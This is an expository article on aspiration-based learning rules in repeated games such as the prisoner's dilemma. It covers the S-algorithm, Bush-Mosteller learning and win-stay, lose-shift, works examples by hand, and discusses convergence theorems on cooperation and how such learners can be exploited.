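# Aspiration-based learning in repeated games: cooperation and exploitation

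## How an aspiration-based learner works, and what counts as exploiting it

Aspiration-based learning is a family of simple rules for making repeated choices. The learner has a target payoff, called its aspiration level. It keeps an action while the payoff meets the target, tries another when the payoff falls short, and raises or lowers the target with experience. Mathematical psychologists formulated such rules in the 1950s, and economists and computer scientists later applied them to games. In a game the other player may also be adapting, which raises the questions of whether two such learners will come to cooperate and whether a hostile opponent can exploit one.

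### Good enough instead of best

The idea behind these rules comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which proposed that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and stop at the first action that leads to a satisfactory one. Economic theory of the time assumed that they rank all possible outcomes and compute which action leads to the highest one, but Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. Under Simon's proposal, someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This was Simon's main reply to the objection that a rational seller would want $25,000 rather than $16,000.

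Settling for a good option can save enormous effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked for a good move rather than the best one, as a maximizer would, and needed to consider fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried. By 1956 he was using the verb "satisfice" for this kind of choice.

Simon also suggested, in what he called a vague principle, that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Repeated failure lowers the target until some option meets it, so the search does not go on forever. Because the target changes with experience, the rule describes learning as well as a single choice.

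Satisficing also differs from a more modest kind of maximizing, in which a player forms beliefs about what the opponent will do next and plays the best response to them. The standard example is fictitious play, in which the player counts how often the opponent has used each action and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against those frequencies. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) point out in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* that such a player must know its own payoff function, observe the opponent's past moves and calculate an optimal reply, none of which a satisficer does.

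### The game, and why repetition changes it

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs used throughout are these, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. A player who best-responds to beliefs about the partner's next move therefore always defects, and two such players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

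When the same two players repeat the game indefinitely, however, mutual cooperation can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The folk theorem shows that there are infinitely many such equilibria. But if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, note that one can avoid this problem by letting each further round occur only with some probability, so that neither player knows when play will end.

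Aspiration-based learners do not reason backwards from the last round. Repetition matters for them because of feedback. In a large population where partners change every round, a player who starts defecting keeps collecting the extra point, because one player's behavior barely affects what the next partner does. With a fixed partner, defecting lowers that partner's payoff, the partner changes its behavior, and the gain soon disappears. Bendor and colleagues observe that the resulting play looks like deliberate punishment, although neither player intends any.

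### The S-algorithm, worked by hand

The simplest complete rule is the S-algorithm. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) states it for any number of players and actions. In each round, the learner does two things.

1. If its last payoff was at least as high as the aspiration it held in that round, it repeats its last action. Otherwise it draws an action at random, all of them equally likely, including the one it just played.
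2. After seeing the new payoff, it updates its target: new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures persistence. The aspiration is therefore a weighted average of the starting value and past payoffs, with recent payoffs counting most.

In this example, two S-algorithm players, A and B, have λ = 0.8 and starting aspirations of 3.5. A λ this low makes the aspirations move fast enough to follow on paper. Suppose the random draws come out as follows, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

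| Round | A's aspiration | B's aspiration | Actions (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Who meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | D, D | 1, 1 | neither |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | C, D | 0, 4 | B |
| 3 | 2.40 | 3.20 | D, D | 1, 1 | neither |
| 4 | 2.12 | 2.76 | C, C | 3, 3 | both |
| 5 | 2.30 | 2.81 | C, C | 3, 3 | both |
| 6 | 2.44 | 2.85 | C, C | 3, 3 | both |

After round 1 each aspiration becomes 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.0, and both players draw at random. In round 2 B gets 4 for defecting on a cooperator, so B must defect again in round 3, while A draws again and also happens to defect. Both payoffs then fall short of the players' aspirations, so both draw again, and in round 4 both happen to cooperate. They cooperate from then on. Each aspiration rises towards 3 without passing it, so a payoff of 3 is always enough.

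Luck played a part, because if a player's aspiration has sunk to 1.2 and the player then gets 0, it drops to 0.96, and below 1 mutual defection also satisfies the player. A higher λ makes this less likely, because the players have time to try more combinations before their aspirations move far. With λ = 0.8, four straight rounds of mutual defection take an aspiration from 3 to below 2; with λ = 0.99, it takes 69 rounds. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved that, under a similar rule, two players end up cooperating most of the time if their aspirations adjust slowly enough and are subject to rare random shocks.

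### Changing probabilities instead of actions

Bush-Mosteller learning also compares payoff with aspiration, but it uses the result to adjust the player's probability of cooperating, whereas an S-algorithm player either keeps its current action or draws again. This is close to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, which says that satisfaction strengthens a response, discomfort weakens it, and more of either has a larger effect.

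The update has two steps. The player first converts its payoff into a stimulus s between −1 and 1. In the version that the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache used,

s = ℓ × (payoff − aspiration) / (the larger of 4 − aspiration and aspiration − 0),

where ℓ, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Then, writing p for the probability of the action just played, the player moves p to p + (1 − p)s if the stimulus is positive and to p + ps if it is negative.

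*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) studies this rule with the payoffs used here and the aspiration fixed at 2. If ℓ = 0.5 and both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, matching actions raise both probabilities to 0.625. When both cooperate, each gets 3, and the stimulus of 0.25 makes cooperation more likely. When both defect, the stimulus of −0.25 makes defection less likely. Mismatched actions have a larger effect, lowering both probabilities of cooperating to 0.25, because defecting gave one player 4 and cooperating gave the other 0.

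In other versions the aspiration also changes. Masuda and Nakamura update it by the same rule as the S-algorithm, writing h for 1 − λ. They also replace the stimulus formula with a steeper curve, so a payoff only modestly above or below the aspiration can push the probability almost to 1 or 0.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

If that curve becomes infinitely steep and the aspiration stays fixed, the player's behavior no longer involves chance. The player repeats its action after any payoff that meets its aspiration and switches after any other, a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. When the aspiration lies between 1 and 3, this rule coincides with Pavlov, a well-known strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs of 3 and 4 then count as wins and payoffs of 0 and 1 as losses, so the player cooperates next if both players have just chosen the same action and defects otherwise.

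If the aspiration is between 0 and 1, mutual defection counts as a win, so two defectors never stop defecting. If it is between 3 and 4, mutual cooperation counts as a loss, so the players abandon it as soon as they reach it.

Inside the range, a pair of such players recovers quickly from a mistake. Suppose both are cooperating and one defects by accident.

- In the round of the mistake, the defector gets 4 and the partner 0.
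- In the next round the defector, having won, defects again. The partner, having lost, switches to defection. Both get 1.
- In the round after that both switch, and they are cooperating again.

Mutual cooperation would have given each player 6 points over the two disturbed rounds. Instead, the player who slipped collects 5, a loss of one point, and the partner collects 1, a loss of five. Bendor and colleagues describe the same sequence for players who adjust probabilities. The first defection makes both players more inclined to defect, for opposite reasons, and mutual defection then disappoints them both.

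Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, handles the same accident badly. Two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating defections, averaging 2 each, until another mistake interrupts them. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) explains that a tit-for-tat player that has started defecting resumes cooperation after the partner cooperates, while a win-stay, lose-shift player does so after the partner defects. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) credited the success of win-stay, lose-shift in their evolutionary simulations to its ability to correct mistakes and to exploit unconditional cooperators. After one accidental defection against a partner who always cooperates, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 4 and therefore keeps defecting.

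The two-round recovery requires that the players move at the same time and always switch actions after a loss. When players take turns and sometimes err, every stable cooperative strategy that remembers only the last round has to randomize, according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022). Two S-algorithm players whose aspirations stay between 1 and 3 also return to cooperation, but they take ten rounds on average because each chooses an action at random after a payoff below its aspiration.

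### Maximin, secure and efficient

Win-stay, lose-shift has a serious weakness against an opponent who always defects. It cooperates and gets 0, switches to defection and gets 1, counts that as a loss too, and switches back. Because its target never falls, it never settles on defection. It averages 0.5 for as long as the game lasts, while defecting every time would earn it 1.

Crandall and Goodrich provide the terms for judging such failures. The *maximin payoff* is the most a player can guarantee itself with one fixed action. To find it, take the worst payoff each action can bring and pick the largest of these. Cooperating can bring 0 and defecting at worst 1, so in this game the maximin payoff is 1. (In some games a player can guarantee more by randomizing between actions. Here it cannot.)

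A learning rule is *secure* if, with high probability, its long-run average payoff is at least the maximin payoff minus a small margin, whatever the other players do. Win-stay, lose-shift fails this test. An S-algorithm player passes it against the constant defector, because payoffs of 0 and 1 pull its aspiration below 1, and the next time it defects, the payoff of 1 meets its aspiration and it keeps defecting. Passing against the constant defector isn't enough for security, though, because an opponent that adapts its behavior can raise the learner's aspirations with generous payoffs so that it abandons its safe action, a tactic known as pumping. Security also applies only to the long run, so a secure rule may lose a good deal before it settles.

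A rule is *efficient* if players who all use it learn, with high probability, to play an outcome that no other outcome improves on by more than a small margin for every player. Mutual defection doesn't meet this standard, because mutual cooperation gives both players two points more. Mutual cooperation does meet it, but so does the unfair outcome in which one player always defects and the other always cooperates, because any change that helps the cooperator lowers the defector's payoff.

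### Two ways to lose

Exploitation can mean two things. In the simpler sense, a learner is exploited when it earns less than its maximin payoff. This happens to win-stay, lose-shift against a constant defector, where it would have earned more by defecting throughout. Crandall and Goodrich distinguish two ways this can happen to an S-algorithm player. It may settle permanently on an action whose payoff is too low, or an opponent may keep it from ever settling while its average payoff stays low.

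In the other kind of harm, the learner earns more than its maximin payoff, but the opponent takes most of the gain. For example, an opponent of a win-stay, lose-shift player can repeat a cycle of cooperating once and defecting twice. The learner cooperates in the first two rounds, gets 0 in the second, and switches to defection in the third. Mutual defection in that round makes it switch back to cooperation, and the cycle restarts. The learner earns 3, 0 and 1, an average of 1.33, while the opponent earns 3, 4 and 1, an average of 2.67. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the opponent gets five-sixths of the combined improvement.

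The definition of security does not rule this out. Whether it counts as exploitation depends on what the learner's payoff is compared with. The learner earns more than under mutual defection, but less than the average of 2 it would have got by defecting in every round of the same cycle, and much less than the 3 a round it would get with a partner who always cooperated. The opponent also earns less than the 3 a round it would get from steady cooperation, so an opponent interested only in its own payoff would not do this, while one that wanted to earn more than the learner might. The opponent's loss is small, and it would disappear if defecting against a cooperator earned 5 instead of 4, as in Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, because the cycle would then earn the opponent exactly 3 a round.

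A learner of this kind cannot detect the lopsided split. It needs only a list of its own actions and a record of its own choices and payoffs. It need not know the payoff table, the other player's moves, or even that there is another player. The rules can therefore be used where fictitious play cannot, but a learner averaging 1.33 cannot tell whether its opponent is collecting 2.67 or doing as badly as itself. It also cannot work out its maximin payoff in advance, and has to discover by trial what it can count on. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, asked when adjusting the target is enough to turn satisficing into optimizing. Their results for two-player, two-action games suggest that in many social interactions a rule based only on the player's own payoff cannot be enough.

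## Proof that two slowly adapting learners end up cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, at least, two players can learn to cooperate by responding only to their own payoffs. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) proves this for players whose aspirations adjust slowly, but the theorem requires both players to follow the same rule.

### The rule

Each player carries two things from one round to the next: its last action and its aspiration. They change in three steps.

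1. A player whose payoff met its aspiration repeats its action. A player whose payoff fell short repeats it with a probability that shrinks as the shortfall grows, and otherwise switches.
2. The aspiration moves towards the payoff as in the S-algorithm, more slowly the closer λ is to 1.
3. With a small probability η, the aspiration then trembles, meaning that a random draw from around the updated level replaces it. The two players tremble independently.

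However bad the payoff, the probability of repeating never drops to zero. This is the rule's inertia. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applies the same rule to bargaining and spells out two more requirements: the probability has to start falling as soon as there is any shortfall, and it has to fall gradually, without a jump. One function that fits, and that Napel used in simulations, is

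probability of repeating = the larger of 0.7 and (1 − shortfall).

The numerical examples below all use this switching rule. A player with an aspiration of 3.1 switches 10% of the time after a payoff of 3, and 30% of the time after a payoff of 0. An S-algorithm player with two actions would switch half the time in both cases, and its aspiration would never tremble. Napel suggests that trembles can stand for good or bad experiences in some other game, news of how another pair is doing, the weather, or last night's sleep.

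### What the theorem states

The theorem covers a set of symmetric games with two players and two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma, coordination games (in which the players gain by matching each other), and games of common interest (in which the same outcome is best for both).

Trembles eventually erase the influence of the starting point. For any fixed η above 0 and λ below 1, the share of rounds spent in each outcome settles at a value that does not depend on the players' first actions or aspirations. Write S(η, λ) for the share of rounds in which both cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma this share approaches 1 if η goes to 0 first and λ goes to 1 afterwards:

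lim (λ → 1) of [ lim (η → 0) of S(η, λ) ] = 1.

The order of the limits matters because the proof works only if play settles after one tremble before the next arrives. An aspiration takes a few multiples of 1/(1 − λ) rounds to settle, and about 1/(2η) rounds pass between trembles. With λ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001, aspirations settle in a few hundred rounds and trembles are about 5,000 rounds apart. If λ went to 1 first, with η fixed, the next tremble would arrive long before aspirations had settled after the last one.

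Cooperating "most of the time" therefore refers to a long-run share of rounds. It allows for lapses, which continue as long as the trembles do, and it puts no limit on how long cooperation takes to start. With η = 0.0001 and half of all trembles going up, two players stuck in mutual defection wait an average of 10,000 rounds for an upward tremble. Making trembles rarer brings the players closer to the theorem's conditions but lengthens the wait in proportion, so simulations are a better guide to how long cooperation takes in practice.

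### Why defection gives way and cooperation holds

Without trembles, play comes to rest only when both players keep repeating their actions and each player's aspiration equals their own payoff. The game used as the running example has four such states.

| Actions (A, B) | Aspirations (A, B) | What an upward tremble usually leads to when λ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | a detour, then back to C, C |
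| D, D | 1, 1 | C, C |
| C, D | 0, 4 | C, C |
| D, C | 4, 0 | C, C |

Play is certain to reach one of these states eventually, because from any position there is some chance that inertia keeps both players repeating their current actions until their aspirations have adapted to the payoffs. Which state they reach depends on where they start and on luck.

Now suppose trembles are so rare that only one matters at a time. Only an upward tremble can make the players switch actions. After a downward tremble, the payoff still meets the target, and the target rises back to its earlier level.

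The first case is mutual defection, where a tremble raises A's aspiration from 1 to 1.1. A's payoff now falls slightly short, so A switches with a probability of 10% per round, which declines as the aspiration sinks back towards 1. With λ = 0.99, A is more than 99.9% certain to switch before its aspiration returns to 1. With λ = 0.8, the chance is only 40%. When A does cooperate, it gets 0 and B gets 4. The 4 pulls B's aspiration above 1, so when A goes back to defecting, a payoff of 1 no longer satisfies B either. When one player cooperates and the other defects, they get 4 points in total, compared with 2 for mutual defection, so the sum of their aspirations tends to rise. Eventually both switch from defection to cooperation in the same round. Each then gets 3, which is more than either was aiming for, so they keep cooperating.

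A tremble affects mutual cooperation differently. Suppose both aspirations are 3 and A's trembles to 3.1. A soon defects and gets 4, while B gets 0. B then switches to defection, and both get 1, far below their aspirations. Each player switches with a probability of 30% whenever its payoff is below its aspiration, and they take 30 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation. During those rounds A averages 1.85 and B averages 1.41. With λ = 0.99, this lowers A's aspiration by about 0.3, to below 3, so mutual cooperation satisfies both players again.

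For the players to end up in mutual defection instead, their aspirations have to fall from about 3 almost to 1. The direct route is for inertia to keep both players defecting round after round. The chance that both repeat after a large shortfall is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 per round. With λ = 0.8, they need nine such rounds before the shortfall drops below 0.3 and repeating becomes more likely, which has a probability of about 1 in 600. With λ = 0.99, they need 189 rounds, and the probability is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸.

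The lopsided states are also fragile. A player keeps cooperating against a defector only because its aspiration has fallen to 0, the payoff it receives. After any upward tremble in its aspiration, 0 is no longer enough, so the player starts defecting and its partner stops getting 4. The players then reach mutual cooperation much as they do from mutual defection.

The long-run share depends on the ratio of these probabilities. Suppose that half of all trembles at mutual defection lead to cooperation, and that one in a thousand trembles at mutual cooperation leads to defection. Ignoring the lopsided states, the players then spend about 500 rounds cooperating for every round defecting. The tremble probability cancels out because the transition rates in both directions are proportional to it.

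The argument also depends on the size of the temptation to defect. If defecting on a cooperator paid T instead of 4, A would average (T + 1)/2.7 during the detour from cooperation. This average exceeds 3 only when T is above 7.1, and a payoff of 4 is well below that. With T above 7.1, A's aspiration would start out rising during the detour, and this argument would no longer show that cooperation returns.

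### Fast updating and missing inertia

The argument fails if aspirations move too fast. In the extreme case of λ = 0, each player's aspiration is simply its previous payoff. Suppose the players are cooperating and A defects once after a tremble, so that A gets 4 and B gets 0. There is a 70% chance that inertia keeps B cooperating for one more round. If it does, B gets 0 again, which meets its aspiration of 0, so B is satisfied. A then keeps defecting and B keeps cooperating until the next tremble.

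If B switches instead, both get 1. Cooperation would return if both now switched together, but B's payoff has just risen from 0 to 1, so B has no reason to switch again. The most likely result is permanent mutual defection. As long as no aspiration can rise above 4, a single tremble can end cooperation but cannot restore it, so two such players hardly ever cooperate when trembles are rare.

Inertia matters less in the running game than in a coordination game. In the running game, players who always switched after a large shortfall would still return to cooperation by the short route that win-stay, lose-shift takes, although the limit on T would drop from 7.1 to 5. In a coordination game, two players might get a point each for choosing the same side of the road and nothing otherwise. After a mismatch, both get less than they aspire to, and if both always switch, they keep mismatching while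 their aspirations fall towards 0. With inertia, one of them will eventually switch while the other stays, so their choices match.

### An error in the proof

Karandikar and colleagues' proof replaces the full process with a simpler one, in which a single player trembles and play then runs undisturbed until it comes to rest. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, found a mistake in the justification for this replacement. The proof assumed that the one-tremble process is "strong Feller", which means roughly that a tiny change in the starting position can only cause a tiny change in the probability of any set of outcomes. The process lacks this property because, when only one player trembles, no random noise is added to the other player's aspiration, so a slightly different start gives that aspiration a different exact value with certainty.

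Chasparis and colleagues derived the same limit without the faulty assumption, for any finite number of players and actions. Their result also supports Napel's proof, which relies on the same step. But their theorem about efficient outcomes applies to a class of coordination games that excludes the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector facing a cooperator earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. The conclusion for the prisoner's dilemma still depends on the remainder of the 1998 argument, the comparison of how easily trembles lead into and out of each state.

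The theorem also assumes that players observe their payoffs exactly. If a payoff of 3 sometimes registered as 2.9, a player with an aspiration of 3 would be disappointed, and mutual cooperation would no longer be a state of rest. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) notes that earlier work on aspiration-based learning had not investigated noisy payoffs, although they occur in many engineering applications.

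### Changing the game or the aspiration

Pazgal (1997) and Kim (1999), in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, studied games in which both players like the same outcome best. The prisoner's dilemma is not one of them, since each player does best there by defecting while the other cooperates. The difficulty in common interest games is that trying for the best outcome can be risky. In one version of the stag hunt, two players get 4 each if both choose the ambitious action and 3 each if both choose the safe one. If they choose differently, the safe player gets 2 and the ambitious one gets 0. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, the safe action averages 2.5 and the ambitious one 2, so economists call the safe outcome risk-dominant.

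Kim proved that the efficient outcome is the only long-run result if aspirations start close enough to the efficient payoff and adjust slowly enough. In coordination games, the stronger the conflict between efficiency and risk, the longer the players take to settle on an outcome. Pazgal likewise found that if starting aspirations are high enough and the trembles are of certain kinds, the players reach the outcome best for both with probability close to 1. Simulations suggested that the exact form of the tremble made little difference.

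Both results require high starting aspirations, unlike the 1998 theorem. Fujiyama (2007), in *Updating Valuations and Stochastic Dynamics on Coordination*, lists other differences. Players in Pazgal's and Kim's models remember how each action has performed. When they give one up, they switch to the action with the best total record relative to their current aspiration. In Pazgal's model, the aspiration also moves towards the highest payoff the player has ever received, which keeps it high. Bendor and colleagues instead required aspirations to match long-run average payoffs.

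Fujiyama's own model shows how much the outcome depends on having a single aspiration. Its players keep a separate value for each action, play the action with the higher value, and move that value one step towards each payoff they get. They occasionally choose the wrong action. In coordination games where efficiency and risk conflict, they end up at the risk-dominant outcome. They abandon an action when its value drops below that of the alternative, and the alternative's value cannot stay high for long. Players who follow the 1998 rule and have become used to a payoff of 4 keep an aspiration above 3 for a long time, so the safe outcome does not satisfy them.

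Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, returned to the prisoner's dilemma and set each player's aspiration equal to the plain average of all past payoffs. The aspiration therefore adapts more slowly as play continues. After 1,000 rounds, a new payoff closes only about a thousandth of the gap between the average and that payoff. Players repeat an action if its payoff exceeds the average and otherwise switch with some probability. Cho and Matsui proved that the players cooperate in the limit if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is modest. The upper bound on T in the running game is consistent with this result, because a large enough temptation rewards the player who breaks off cooperation.

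### Whether stubbornness pays

Mutual cooperation gives both players the same payoff, so the 1998 theorem doesn't settle what happens when the players prefer different efficient outcomes. Napel studied this in a small bargaining game. A proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one. The responder can accept a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, or reject it, which leaves both with nothing.

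Napel proved that, with rare trembles and slow updating, the players almost always reach one of the two efficient splits. If trembles can move aspirations far from the equal split but only a little way from the unequal one, the players spend almost all their time at the unequal split. If the reverse is true, they spend almost all their time at the equal split. If large jumps are possible from both, both splits persist. Standard game theory predicts only the unequal split, because a rational responder would accept 1 rather than get nothing.

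In simulations with λ = 0.8 and each player trembling in one round out of 20, the players split equally in 62% of rounds and unequally in 37%. They failed to agree in only 1.5%, even though these settings are far from the theorem's limits. Napel then varied the players' characteristics.

Other things being equal, the more stubborn player got more, whether it was more stubborn about actions (a higher minimum probability of repeating an action after a large shortfall) or about aspirations (a higher λ). When the proposer wants more than 2 and the responder wants more than 1, no outcome satisfies both, and whoever gives in first usually ends up with the split it likes less. But when both players were stubborn about their actions, low offers and rejections became more common and their combined payoff fell.

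Players also gained from less stubborn behavior, namely reacting quickly to small shortfalls and trembling often and by large amounts. An upward tremble can prompt a player to challenge a split it dislikes, and the player sometimes wins. A downward tremble does no harm to a player enjoying its favorite split, because the other player doesn't notice. These results all come from simulations of one game in which both players follow the rule.

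### When only one player follows the rule

The cooperation in the 1998 theorem depends on how the partner responds to a defection. Suppose B always cooperates. A may cooperate for a long time with an aspiration of 3, but once an upward tremble leads it to try defecting, it keeps defecting, as a win-stay, lose-shift player would. The theorem rules this out for two learners only because a learner in B's position would switch after getting 0.

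If B always defects, A settles on defection, as an S-algorithm player does, apart from brief experiments after trembles.

More sophisticated opponents are harder to deal with. Crandall and Goodrich showed that the S-algorithm, which is based on Karandikar and colleagues' rule but leaves out the trembles, cannot guarantee security against every opponent in every game. Even small departures from the rule can ruin cooperation. Suppose B follows the rule except that its aspiration stays fixed at 3.5. A payoff of 3 never satisfies B, so it keeps breaking off cooperation, and the players cooperate in only one round out of ten. When A's updating is very slow, its aspiration settles near its average payoff of 1.57, while B averages 1.97. By refusing to adjust, B earns more than A but about a point a round less than it would from steady cooperation, and A loses even more.

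## Which outcomes can last, and how starting aspirations matter

Karandikar and colleagues proved that two players in their model end up cooperating most of the time, whatever their starting aspirations. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray studied similar learners, but in their models either mutual cooperation or mutual defection can last, and the players' starting aspirations help determine which one does.

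In the 1994 model of Bendor and colleagues, each player's aspiration stays fixed throughout the game. Players adjust only their probability of choosing each action, as in Bush-Mosteller learning. The game can have any number of actions, and the two players can use different learning rules if both rules meet a few conditions. A success must raise the probability of an action by at least a minimum rate. After a failure, every other action must have some chance of being chosen next, and a single failure must not rule out an action the player had favored. Bush-Mosteller learning meets these conditions, but win-stay, lose-shift does not, because it always drops an action after one loss.

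### Where play settles when aspirations are fixed

An outcome is *mutually favourable* if it pays both players strictly more than their aspirations. An action is *one-sided* if it always pays the player who takes it more than that player's aspiration, and always pays the partner less than the partner's aspiration, whatever the partner does. (Bendor and colleagues' own term is "uniformly good and bad".)

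Suppose that nobody trembles, that no payoff exactly equals an aspiration, and that the game has at least one mutually favourable outcome or one-sided action. Then, with probability 1, either the players eventually repeat a mutually favourable outcome forever, or one player eventually repeats a one-sided action forever.

When both players in the running game have aspirations of 2.9, mutual cooperation is mutually favourable because it gives each of them 3. Every other outcome disappoints at least one player. Defection is not one-sided, because it yields only 1 against another defector. The players must therefore end up cooperating permanently.

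In a simple version of Bush-Mosteller learning with two actions, a player that receives a satisfactory payoff halves the probability of the action it didn't play. If the payoff is unsatisfactory, the player halves the probability of the action it just played.

- After mutual defection, both players halve their probability of defecting, so each cooperates in the next round with a probability of at least 1/2.
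- After one player defects on the other, both halve their probability of cooperating. The chance that both defect next is at least 1/4, and mutual defection then turns them towards cooperation.
- After mutual cooperation, both halve their probability of defecting.

When two players each have a 1/2 probability of cooperating, a run of mutual cooperation raises each player's probability to 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The chance that neither ever defects is (1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …)², or about 1/12. Even just after a lone defection, the players have at least a 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48 chance of starting permanent cooperation within two rounds. They get another such chance each time a run of cooperation breaks, so one run eventually lasts.

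The minimum rate of learning is essential here, because if the players' probability of cooperating got stuck at 99%, one of them would eventually defect and end the run. In their general proof, Bendor and colleagues use the minimum rate to derive a lower bound on the chance of an unbroken run. Let p be the probability that both players choose the favourable outcome, and suppose that each success raises it to at least pᵏ, with k below 1. The chance of an unbroken run is then at least p^M, where M = 1/(1 − k). With the halving rule, k can be 1/2, so for p = 1/4 the bound is 1/16, slightly below the true value of 1/12.

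Unequal aspirations can leave one player much worse off. Suppose A aspires to 0.5 and B to 2. Mutual cooperation still satisfies both, but A's defection always satisfies A and never satisfies B, because it gives A at least 1 and B at most 1. If both players start with some chance of each action, they may end up cooperating permanently, or A may end up defecting permanently. If A defects permanently, B cooperates half the time under the halving rule, so A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5, which is below B's maximin payoff of 1. A exploits B without planning to, because defecting meets A's low aspiration, while B's fixed aspiration of 2 keeps B from settling for the 1 point a round it could get by defecting.

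### Aspirations that match experience

A player who averages a payoff of 0.5 over thousands of rounds is unlikely to keep aspiring to 2. Bendor and colleagues therefore looked for outcomes with consistent aspirations, meaning aspirations equal to the long-run average payoffs they lead to.

Consistency by itself excludes very little. Two players who are certain to defect and who both aspire to 1 get 1 in every round and have no reason to change. Any other fixed pair of actions can also last if each player aspires to the payoff it receives from them. The model therefore adds trembles: in each round, with a small probability ε, a player discards its action probabilities and draws new ones at random, but its aspiration does not tremble. For given aspirations, these trembles eventually erase the influence of the players' initial action probabilities, so the long-run average payoffs depend only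 on the aspirations, the learning rules and the trembles.

There are two versions of the requirement:

- *Exact consistency*: aspirations equal average payoffs while the players are still trembling, for a sequence of tremble probabilities that shrinks to zero.
- *Near consistency*: aspirations have to equal average payoffs only in the limit, as trembles disappear.

For example, two cooperators who occasionally tremble might average 2.99 instead of 3. Exact consistency then requires them to aspire to 2.99, while near consistency lets them aspire to 3.

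Mutual cooperation in the running game passes the stricter test. With both aspirations fixed at 2.9, the players' average payoff approaches 3 as trembles disappear, because without trembles play can only end in permanent cooperation. If they trembled in every round and drew their probabilities uniformly, they would average 2. The average changes continuously with the tremble probability ε, so it is exactly 2.9 for some ε. Repeating the argument for aspirations of 2.99, 2.999 and so on gives the required sequence.

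Bendor and colleagues proved that, in symmetric games generally, an efficient outcome that gives both players equal payoffs is exactly consistent as long as some other feasible outcome is worse for both. So two identical firms choosing how much to produce can sustain collusive profits without communicating.

For games that may be asymmetric, they proved a similar result using near consistency. Any efficient pair of fixed actions can last if it gives each player more than that player's maximin payoff. A game may have several such pairs. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a film. Each gets 3 for meeting at their own favorite, 2 for meeting at the other's, and nothing for going alone. Meeting at the concert and meeting at the film can both last, each supported by its own pair of aspirations.

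Most inefficient mixtures cannot last. If some single outcome would give both players more than their current averages, those averages are not even nearly consistent, except possibly when one player's average equals a payoff that player can get in a single round. For example, two players who split their time evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection average 2 each. But if both aspired to 2, they would end up cooperating permanently and averaging 3.

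If both players are learners of this kind, the theorem also rules out the split of 1.33 and 2.67 that a cycling opponent can impose on a win-stay, lose-shift player. With those aspirations, too, play can settle only on mutual cooperation. By contrast, under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient, forward-looking players can sustain both of these inefficient averages in equilibrium.

Some unequal results remain possible. If the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only A defects, A averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5, and no single outcome would give both players more. Bendor and colleagues showed that any unequal result with nearly consistent aspirations in the prisoner's dilemma must give one player more than the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the other an amount between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. They did not establish whether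 such results occur.

### Why mutual defection survives

To find out whether mutual defection can last, Bendor and colleagues studied games with these payoffs, where b is greater than a and a is greater than 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b, b | 0, x |
| Defect | x, 0 | a, a |

The simplified learning rule allows only a finite list of probabilities and adds inertia, so a player sometimes leaves its probabilities unchanged after a payoff. Mutual cooperation is exactly consistent in all of these games. Mutual defection is nearly consistent if and only if x is greater than a. In a prisoner's dilemma, x is greater than b, and so greater than a, so mutual defection is always nearly consistent.

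When both players aspire to the payoff from mutual defection, mutual defection is harder to leave than to enter, because a player who gets exactly what it aspires to does not change its behavior. In the running example, this payoff is 1.

- Suppose both are defecting, and A trembles and cooperates. A gets 0 and gradually returns to defection. B gets either 4 or 1, is never disappointed, and keeps defecting. To reach cooperation, both players have to tremble at about the same time.
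- Suppose both are cooperating, and A trembles and defects. A gets 4 and becomes more inclined to defect. B gets 0 and also turns to defection. Once both are certain to defect, a payoff of 1 satisfies them. A single tremble was enough.

If each player trembles in one round out of 1,000, both tremble together in one round out of a million. As trembles become rarer, the players spend almost all their time in mutual defection, and their average payoff is almost exactly 1, the payoff they aspire to.

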